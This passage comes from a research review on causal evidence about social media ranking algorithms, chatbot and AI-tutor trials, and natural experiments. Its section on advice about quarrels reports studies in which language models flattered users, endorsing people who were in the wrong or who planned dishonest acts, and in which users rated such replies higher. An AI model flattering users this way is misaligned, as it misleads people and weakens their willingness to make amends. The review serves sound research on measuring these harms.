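### Did emergency measures distort the comparison?

Guess's team reported that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the usual Facebook feed than of the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the usual feed was atypical at the time. Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election, which Guess's team had not reported. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

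In a rough calculation, if the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the usual feed is about 59. If emergency measures had cut the usual feed's figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap between the feeds would have been 22% instead of 41%.

The real correction could be smaller, because the drop began on 3 November and overlapped with only the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week experiment, and because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. But a surge in false claims after the election could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

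Outsiders cannot settle this because Meta has not published the full list of measures or their dates. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them from a leaked congressional memo. One used software to estimate the probability that a post broke the rules and reduced the post's distribution in proportion, so a post judged 40% likely to be hate speech would lose 40% of its reach. Meta withdrew some of the measures on 30 November or in early December, while the experiment was still running.

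Guess's team stood by its results. It pointed out that it had urged more caution in interpreting them than Meta had, and its original paper had said that a different ranking system might give different results. The random assignment is also still valid because both groups were studied during the same weeks. But the criticism changes the meaning of the comparison, which was between a chronological feed and an unusually cautious version of Facebook. This undermines any claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation, and leaves open whether that ranking would have polarized the control group more.

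### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess's team took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested that change and also the reverse, turning the algorithm on for people who had been using a chronological feed. The researchers did not need X's help because X let users choose between the two feeds. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

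Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one, and about half of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed switched to the chronological one. The table compares each group of switchers with similar people who kept their original feed.

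| Outcome | Effect of switching on (percentage points) | Effect of switching off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. On an index combining all the policy and current news questions, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect of switching off was 0.02 standard deviations and not significant. A small sample cannot explain the missing effect, because three times as many people took part in the switching-off part of the study as in the switching-on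 part.

Gauthier and colleagues explain their results mainly by the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed showed more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so those follows would still affect what people saw if they later switched the algorithm off.

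The researchers checked this by comparing the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on with those of people who had never left the chronological setting. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in the feeds of people who had switched. A long-term user who turns the algorithm off therefore stops seeing its selections but still follows the accounts it encouraged them to follow.

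The survey figures fit this account. After seven weeks, 40.9% of people new to the algorithm viewed Zelensky unfavourably, compared with 41.0% of those who had used it all along and 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The asymmetry may instead arise because people who had rejected the default feed react differently to an algorithm. They were older and better educated on average and used X more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. The evidence on follows is also more limited than the evidence on attitudes, with only 556 people in the comparison for switching the algorithm on.

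Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization or party allegiance. Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's ranking made readers feel slightly worse about the other side immediately after reading single tweets, but in this experiment seven weeks of the algorithm produced no such detectable change.

Most participants kept to their assigned feed. In the survey, 85% said they had done so always or most of the time, and the researchers observed 89% compliance among those who installed a browser extension. Adjusting for compliance made little difference to the results. The sample is a bigger limitation, because it contained more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans and excluded people who rarely used X. The change in attitudes seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

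The experiment also does not show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. As with TikTok's Republican-leaning recommendations, engagement is one possible explanation, since posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. A deliberate choice by the company could also have had the same effect on users.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a different feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) isolated one kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension intercepted a user's X feed and had a language model check each political post for eight features, such as support for partisan violence, general distrust of others and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if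 it had at least four.

The researchers recruited X users in the summer of 2024, before the presidential election, and 1,256 completed the study. The extension left their feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and in a parallel one it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

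Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.1 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both results are barely statistically significant. They also cover only half of affective polarization, because they leave out participants' feelings towards their own party.

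Compared with the control groups, one treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while the other increased it by only 23%. A few extra posts from one's own side may have a strong effect. But the confidence intervals are so wide that one treatment's effect could be several times as large as the other's, so the apparent symmetry between the effects is weak evidence about how the amount of exposure matters.

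In surveys shown inside the feed, participants also reported feeling about five points less angry when they saw fewer hostile posts and five points angrier when they saw more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it unlikely that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

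Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the change in warmth to about three years of the national rise in hostility between the parties. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the effect could have faded within a week.

### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same approach for much longer and on three platforms. Their extension altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal rankings or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

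- Uprank Bridging moved up posts that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same but also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took positions that people would not expect of them.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
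- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible news organisations with varied political leanings.

The researchers had planned in advance to combine the five groups and compare them with the control group.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization index | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth towards the two parties | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
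| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of positive experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence | No significant change |

The gap in warmth narrowed because participants felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Feeling cooler towards one's own party reduces polarization as researchers define it, but not everyone would call that an improvement.

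The polarization result is also fragile. Polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and the effect on it was significant at the usual 5% level. If the rankings had no effect on any outcome and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. It is somewhat reassuring that all five rankings reduced estimated polarization, but only two did so significantly on their own, "Add News" (by 0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (by 0.042).

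*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, reports that weekly questions inside the feed showed no significant effects. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the in-feed effects were at least as large as those in the final survey. Participation in the Challenge's surveys fell from about 5,700 people before the election to 3,700 in the last survey in January, though Stray and colleagues found no sign that the kind of people who left differed between groups.

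The change worsened users' reported experience by slightly more, in standard deviations, than it reduced their polarization. Most of this worsening came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts that people did not follow. The researchers suggest that these posts may have displaced ones that people valued. Add News also did not significantly improve knowledge of the news, so its effect on polarization needs another explanation.

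In this experiment, the project's claim that platforms can reduce polarization without losing engagement was true for X but not for Facebook or Reddit. The increase on X suggests that a platform's existing ranking does not always maximise the time people spend there. Nobody knows why the platforms differed.

### A custom-built feed on Bluesky

Researchers who compare a platform's own algorithm with an alternative do not know exactly what the platform's algorithm does, and the company may change it during the study. William Brady and his colleagues avoided these problems by using Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*.

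One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to people who post very often and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to constructive posts. Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it.

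People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users found toxic posts. This could affect behaviour if people judge what is acceptable by what they see, but the feed did not significantly change how participants posted, liked or shared over the eight weeks.

After the election, users of the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. Stray and colleagues got a different result, but they altered feeds that large companies had refined for years, whereas Brady's team compared its own new feed with its own imitation of an engagement feed. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not carry over to a platform where supporters of the two parties argue more.

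### Why the results can all be true

Some of the apparent conflict comes from treating "significant" and "not significant" as opposites. The five alternative rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, just below the roughly 0.03 that the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook could detect. One result could therefore have been significant and the other not, even if the true effects were equal. This explanation works less well for the like-minded experiment, which could detect smaller effects.

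The researchers also changed feeds in different ways. A chronological feed reorders all posts, most of which aren't political. For the median Facebook user in 2020, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed and news 6.7%. Among Piccardi and colleagues' participants, 32% of posts concerned politics or social issues, partly because the researchers had excluded people who saw very little politics. Their extension also acted directly on hostile posts, which made up about a tenth of the feed. Unsurprisingly, a targeted change to a highly political feed did more than a general change to a less political one.

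If an algorithm changes whom people follow, an experiment that removes it from long-term users will miss part of its influence, because they still follow those accounts. Nyhan and colleagues had similarly warned that seeing less like-minded content might not reduce polarization as much as seeing more would increase it. They also noted that their experiment could not capture the effects of users' earlier years on Facebook.

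Long-term users can still change, however. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who already used X's algorithm became warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer hostile posts. One possible reason is that the extension pushed down hostile posts even from accounts the user followed, while switching to a chronological feed leaves those accounts in place. If so, an algorithm's effects may be hard to reverse partly because of the accounts people follow, and not only because their opinions have settled.

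Gauthier and colleagues argue that their mechanism could also explain why leaving Facebook has had political effects while switching to a chronological feed has not. In a 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook for a month scored lower on a broad index of polarization. But much of that drop came from a question about the news they had seen, and the experiment found no significant effect on affective polarization.

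Some attitudes are easier to change than others. Many people have felt the same way about the two parties for years but may not have a firm view on a new investigation or a foreign leader. Beliefs about particular questions can shift after very little reading. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes an online experiment in which 1,000 Americans gave their views on six topics before and after seeing feeds of just three posts. Those whose posts came from a personalized engagement ranking ended up with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than those with any other ranking. This was not a field experiment, and it did not test whether the beliefs lasted.

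These explanations are plausible, but researchers proposed most of them after seeing the results. The experiments differ in platform, year, sample and method, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. A direct test of the asymmetry between turning the algorithm on and turning it off would randomly assign new users of a platform to an algorithmic or chronological feed from their first day, then switch half of each group to the other feed a few months later.

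### What happens when everyone's feed changes

All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, but the harms that worry people come from systems that shape everyone's feed at once. Changing everyone's feed can have different effects from changing some people's feeds because of interference, where a change to one user's feed also affects other users.

In the like-minded experiment, researchers changed the feeds of about 12,000 of the 231 million monthly Facebook users in the United States, or roughly one in 20,000. If those users had been scattered at random, only about one in 67 people with 300 friends would have had a friend in the treatment group. The chronological-feed experiment had the same problem, because participants with the new feed still saw posts from friends with algorithmic feeds, who could pass on whatever the algorithm had shown them.

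A simple model shows what such a comparison leaves out. Suppose that a person's hostility towards the other party depends on their own feed and on the feeds of the people around them:

Hostility = 50 − d × (1 if the person has the new feed, otherwise 0) − s × (share of other people who have it)

Here d is the direct effect of the person's own feed, and s is the spillover from other people's feeds. Suppose d is 1 and s is 2, with the spillover arising because calmer users write calmer posts for others to read.

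| Share of users with the new feed | Hostility with new feed | Hostility with old feed | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| Half | 48 | 49 | 1 |
| Everyone | 47 | No one left to compare | None |

Giving everyone the new feed lowers hostility by 3 points, from 50 to 47. But comparing individuals who have the new feed with those who don't shows a difference of only 1 point, however many people take part, because the spillover affects both groups equally.

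Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did. They cite evidence that less polarized people share less polarizing material, and they expect creators to adjust to whatever the new ranking rewards. Their browser extension also worked only on computers, although people do most of their social media reading on phones.

But spillovers can also counteract a change. Publishers might learn to disguise hostile posts with the compassionate language that a bridging ranking favours. In a chronological feed, they could post more often to stay near the top. In the model, s would then be negative, and the effect of changing everyone's feed would be smaller than the experiment suggested, or would reverse. An individual-level experiment therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the effect of a platform-wide change.

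Researchers can capture some spillovers by assigning whole communities to different feeds. A company might change the feed for everyone in 25 towns and leave it alone in 25 others. This costs a great deal of precision, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

1 + (people per town − 1) × correlation within towns

With 200 participants in each town and a correlation of only 0.02, this factor is about 5. An experiment with 10,000 people would then need an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations to reach significance, compared with 0.04 with individual assignment. Changing a whole town's feed might have a large enough effect to make up for this loss of precision, but only if the spillovers reinforce the direct effect. Friendships and news also cross town boundaries, so even this design would capture only part of the effect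 of changing a platform's ranking for a whole country.

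## Randomised trials of chatbots and other generative tools

A conversation with a chatbot usually has one user, so interference is less of a problem in chatbot trials than in trials of shared feeds. Deciding what to measure is harder. Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, so a trial that recorded only approval could count a harm as a success. The most informative trials measure users' approval separately from the effects on them.

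### Four weeks of daily conversation

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The versions were text, a neutral voice and an "engaging" voice that responded with more emotion. Some participants chose their own topics. Others received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

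After controlling for time spent, people who used the neutral voice (regression coefficient −0.04) or the engaging voice (−0.03) ended the month slightly less lonely than people who used text. These effects are small compared with the standard deviation of starting loneliness scores, which was 0.77 on a four-point scale. Voice users were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than people who chose their own topics.

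These comparisons are only partly experimental because they hold conversation time equal, and the randomly assigned version itself affected how long people talked. They talked for 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If longer conversations make people more dependent, giving everyone the engaging voice would do less good than the coefficients suggest, because people would also talk for longer.

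People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting scores. It is uncertain whether the longer conversations caused this, because the trial did not randomly assign how long people talked. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and also used the chatbot more, and adjusting for starting scores would not account for that. Researchers could test for a causal effect by giving a random half of users a daily time limit and comparing everyone in the two halves, including those who ignored the limit.

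Across all nine groups, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot caused these changes. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

An A/B test that measured minutes of use would have favoured the engaging voice. The trial found no clear evidence that this choice would have harmed the average participant, who talked for a little over five minutes a day. The results may not apply to people who talk to a companion chatbot for hours, because even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day and 71.5% of participants had never used one.

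### Advice about a quarrel

The difference between what people approved of and what benefited them was clearer when they asked for advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models sided with 51% of posters whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

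Overall, the researchers report that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because a relative increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero. That rate was zero because the researchers chose posts in which readers had blamed the poster. A model with poor judgement would often disagree with those readers even if it had no bias towards the user. Zhang and colleagues' test is better at distinguishing bias from poor judgement, because readers had blamed only half of the posters.

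The rates for general advice and for harmful acts also leave out replies that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of 3,027 general advice questions produced a reply that was included, so a high endorsement rate does not mean that most replies endorsed the user.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel posted on Reddit, where readers had blamed the poster, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model set up either to endorse or to criticise their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after endorsement than after criticism.

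| Outcome | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The effect on people's judgement did not depend significantly on whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or on whether the researchers said it came from a person or an AI. Labelling replies "written by AI" would therefore probably not protect users.

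These experiments compared agreeable replies with challenging ones, a comparison missing from Claude's logs. People preferred the agreeable replies, which left them less willing to make amends. Training a model on such ratings would reward it for endorsing users. Users had also liked the flattering GPT-4o update.

It is less certain that endorsement caused the harm, because the experiments had no comparison group that received neutral advice or no advice. The half-point gap in the live chats could mean that endorsement made people less willing to repair the relationship, that criticism made them more willing, or both. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that participants often took them as approval.

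It is also unclear whether everyone who became more confident was wrong. In the live chats, the model received only one side's account, and Cheng and colleagues explained in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations so that people's views could change. They measured intentions immediately after the conversation and did not follow up to see who apologised.

### Practice scores and exam scores

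An AI tool can raise students' scores while they use it but leave them knowing less. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues demonstrated this in a trial published in 2025, with nearly 1,000 students from 50 classrooms at a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a paper that simulates the trial, describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions. After a teacher reviewed the topic, students practised with textbooks and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a version restricted to tutoring-style guidance. They then took an exam without AI.

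The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%, according to the website Live in the Future. Students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot then scored 17% lower in the exam than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring group did about as well as the students without AI, despite its much larger gain in practice. A company that judged these tools by correct answers during practice would have considered both a success.

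*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but milder result from a smaller trial of 148 students, some of whom had an AI tutor for writing mathematical proofs. Their homework improved, but their exam results did not change significantly.

Restricting access does not always improve learning. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that access to an AI tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students. Students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read on their own first.

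Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, randomly assigned undergraduates to write an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without access to off-the-shelf AI. Those with access scored higher on a test taken without AI, kept a smaller advantage a week later and enjoyed learning more, so in this case what students liked also benefited them. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use the AI, so those who used it as a tutor might have remembered more anyway.

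The effects found in four larger trials reported in 2026 differ even in direction. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone, half of which used Google's chatbot in teacher-led lessons. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers remedial mathematics sessions in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly chosen year groups used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. At the University of Maryland, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose instructors whose students would get an optional assistant based on GPT-4o (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes.

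| Trial | Length | Use of the tool | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 8 weeks | 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours | +0.26 on a mathematics test |
| Tennessee | 2 school years | The median student wrote to the tutor on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a mathematics test |
| University of Maryland | 1 semester | About 15% of students ever used it | −0.37 on final grades |
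| 19 universities | Full terms | Varied between classes | +0.26 to +0.32 on exams without AI |

In Sierra Leone, students worked in pairs on one device, and the teacher opened and closed each lesson. Guiding questions appeared in 76% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in only 2%. Teachers said that students rushed to class for these lessons, which suggests that they enjoyed the lessons as well as being helped by them. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial compared these lessons with ordinary ones, so it cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the pair work and lesson structure. A separate company wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini, which is reassuring because Google ran the trial on its own product.

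Students who started with higher scores also benefited more, with the gain rising by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation in starting score. If this relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 and a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06. A class could therefore have a good average gain even though the students who most needed help gained almost nothing.

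The Tennessee trial is better evidence about the effects of practice exercises than about those of AI tutoring. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. A mathematical question or a step of reasoning appeared in 14.5% of messages, and most of the others were short answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

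Comparing heavy users of a tool with lighter users does not show what effect the use had. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on a study in Arizona of an AI mathematics tutor called Goblins. Students who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, but they may have been more motivated. Heavy use was also associated with more loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but this does not show that the use caused the loneliness.

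### The fall in grades at Maryland

The Maryland result is the most worrying of the four and the hardest to explain. Grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations in the comparison between sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimated fall was 0.29 and not significant at the 5% level. Recorded participation on the course website, such as discussion posts, assignments and quizzes, fell by 0.90 in the same-course comparison. The estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

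Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, objects that hardly anyone used the assistant. He quotes the paper's own figures that about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and that about 40% of those did so only once. If the assistant harmed only its users, and 15% of students in the same-course sections used it, the average loss among users would have to be

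0.37 / 0.15 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations

That would take a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class, which is not believable after one or two sessions with a chatbot. Either access changed something for people who did not use the tool, or the two groups of courses differed for another reason. For example, instructors who knew that students had an assistant might have offered less help. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could also make a large difference. The trial is a good reason not to assume that access is harmless, but it is weak evidence that talking to an AI tutor lowers grades.

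Li and colleagues had a stronger outcome measure, because they compared exams that students took without AI before and after the tools arrived. They credit the gain to letting instructors design tools for their own classes, but they did not test that explanation, because no class received a generic chatbot. At Maryland, instructors could also choose the course materials and switch the assistant to a tutoring mode, although Bartanen notes that only two had that mode on at the end of the term.

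Students' approval was a poor guide to learning in this trial too, but here it failed to reflect a benefit. Exam scores rose, while ratings in ordinary course evaluations did not change detectably (−0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.10). A university that relied on course evaluations would have seen no reason to keep the tools. In a separate survey, 16 times as many students said that the AI had improved the course as said that it had made the course worse, but only classes with the tools received that survey, and fewer than half of their students answered.

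A generative tool can harm people other than its user. The education think tank FutureEd describes a randomised trial of an AI assistant for teachers. Students whose teachers had access felt less motivated to learn, and those whose teachers were already weaker also scored lower on final exams. Asking the teachers whether they liked the assistant would not have revealed either effect.

### Better stories that resemble one another

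Generative tools can also cause collective harm without making any individual outcome worse. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which some writers received plot ideas from a generative model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative and enjoyable than those of unassisted writers, but the stories were also more similar to one another. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the tool while the stories as a whole become less varied.

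A hypothetical writing contest shows how a trial can miss a loss of variety when it measures only average quality. Without a chatbot, the entrants spread evenly over 20 plots and their stories average 5 out of 10. When a chatbot suggests the same new plot to everyone, half of the entrants use it, the other half write as before, and the average rises to 6.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
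| Average rating | 5 | 6 |
| Number of different plots | 20 | 21 |
| Chance that two random stories share a plot | 5% | 26% |

The 26% chance that two stories share a plot is the sum of the chance that both use the chatbot's plot (0.5 × 0.5 = 25%) and the chance that neither does but their plots happen to match (0.5 × 0.5 × 5% ≈ 1%). No writer did worse, and the number of plots went up. The loss appears only when someone compares the stories, and it affects people who read several of them.

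The loss of variety also depends on how many people use the tool, which is a form of interference. If one entrant in a hundred took the chatbot's plot, the contest would gain a good story and lose almost no variety. A trial that rates stories one at a time would estimate the same benefit for each writer whether few or many entrants did so.

Other researchers have found similar patterns. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a brainstorming experiment in which ideas produced with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas produced without it. It also cites a comparison in which each human-written essay added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as a GPT-4 essay. That comparison is less relevant to assisted writing, since GPT-4 wrote its essays alone. *AI and jobs* describes a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. They played better but converged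 on similar openings, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to generative systems.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by using ten AI personas to generate 300 plots. The results suggest that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same kind of help. This changes the counterfactual for someone tracing the harm from "no AI" to "AI with more varied suggestions", and makes the provider's design choices more important.

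The size of these effects is also uncertain. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, found that more than 80% of the variation in creativity gains between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, and that the choice of model was the only consistent explanation for higher gains. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that most earlier work on diversity covered only a few fixed combinations of tools, tasks and users. To establish that a rise in similarity harms culture, researchers would also have to show that readers, publishers or later writers end up with less that they value.

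### Rare harms and replaced models

Most of these trials were short. Cheng and colleagues studied the effect of a single reply or conversation, and the MIT and OpenAI trial lasted four weeks. The Tennessee trial ran for two years, but students barely used the tutor. A harm that takes a year of daily use to develop would not appear in any of these results.

The people who take part may also differ from those most at risk. Someone who agrees to talk to ChatGPT for five minutes a day as a task is not necessarily like someone who turns to it at night because nobody else is awake. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues say they chose low-stakes conflicts to limit distress and sensitive disclosures. That was ethically right, but it meant the experiments could not measure the effects of endorsement in dangerous situations.

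Even a representative trial can miss a rare, severe reaction. If one user in 2,000 had such a reaction, a trial with 981 people would have about a 61% chance of including none of them, while a service with 100 million users would have 50,000. The average can also improve while some users are harmed. If 1% of users became lonelier by half a point and the rest became less lonely by 0.02 points, average loneliness would fall by about 0.015 points and the product would look mildly beneficial. Investigators therefore depend largely on case reports and incident records to study mental health crises among chatbot users.

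The products also change faster than researchers can test them. The Sierra Leone trial began with Gemini 2.5 Pro and ended nine weeks later with Gemini 3.0 Pro. In January 2026, partway through the second year of the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default, and it redesigned the tutor again after the trial ended. Cheng and colleagues' measurement of how often models endorse users applies only to the 11 models they tested, and someone would have to repeat it for each new release. Their estimate of how people respond to endorsement should last longer, because the same reply from a newer model would probably affect readers in much the same way.

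## Population data and natural experiments

Some harms do not show up when researchers compare individuals, because each person's experience depends on what everyone else is doing. In a 2023 experiment, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would want to be paid to leave TikTok for a month. The average was $59 if their fellow students stayed. But on average, the students would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave. Nobody had replicated the experiment when Happier Lives Institute's *What are the Top 10 happiest countries in 2026?* (2026) discussed it. If the result holds, a trial that paid individual students to quit while their classmates stayed would mostly measure the effect of missing out. It might find that TikTok makes people happier even if students would be happier with everyone off it.

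National statistics include such group effects but mix them with everything else that changed in the same years. The University of Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre (2026) reports that well-being among young people fell most in English-speaking countries, especially the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, although young people elsewhere used social media about as much. If social media alone had caused the decline, countries with similar use should have seen similar falls.

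### Launches, bans and outages

A natural experiment is an event that changes some people's access to a product for reasons unrelated to how they were already doing. For example, a company may launch its product in some places before others, or a government may ban it for one age group. These events often affect whole communities at once, so they can capture some of the effects of one person's use on other people that trials of scattered individuals miss.

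Outages are less useful for studying slow harms. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all failed for about six hours in October 2021. Nobody chose the timing, so users' earlier moods cannot explain why they went offline. But six hours without Instagram may have very different effects from a year without it, and a worldwide outage leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

Researchers usually analyse launches and bans with a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, college A gets a new app one autumn and college B does not. The table shows the share of students who report low mood.

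| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College A (gets the app) | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| College B (does not) | 16% | 19% | +3 points |

Effect = change at A − change at B = 5 − 3 = 2 points

Comparing the two colleges after the launch would give a difference of 6 points, but 4 of those points existed before it. Looking only at college A would give a change of 5 points, though judging by college B's figures, 3 of those would probably have occurred without the launch.

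The method assumes that without the app, low mood would have risen equally at both colleges. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether low mood was rising equally at both before the app arrived. If it had already been rising by 2 points a year more at A than at B, that trend would account for the whole difference attributed to the app.

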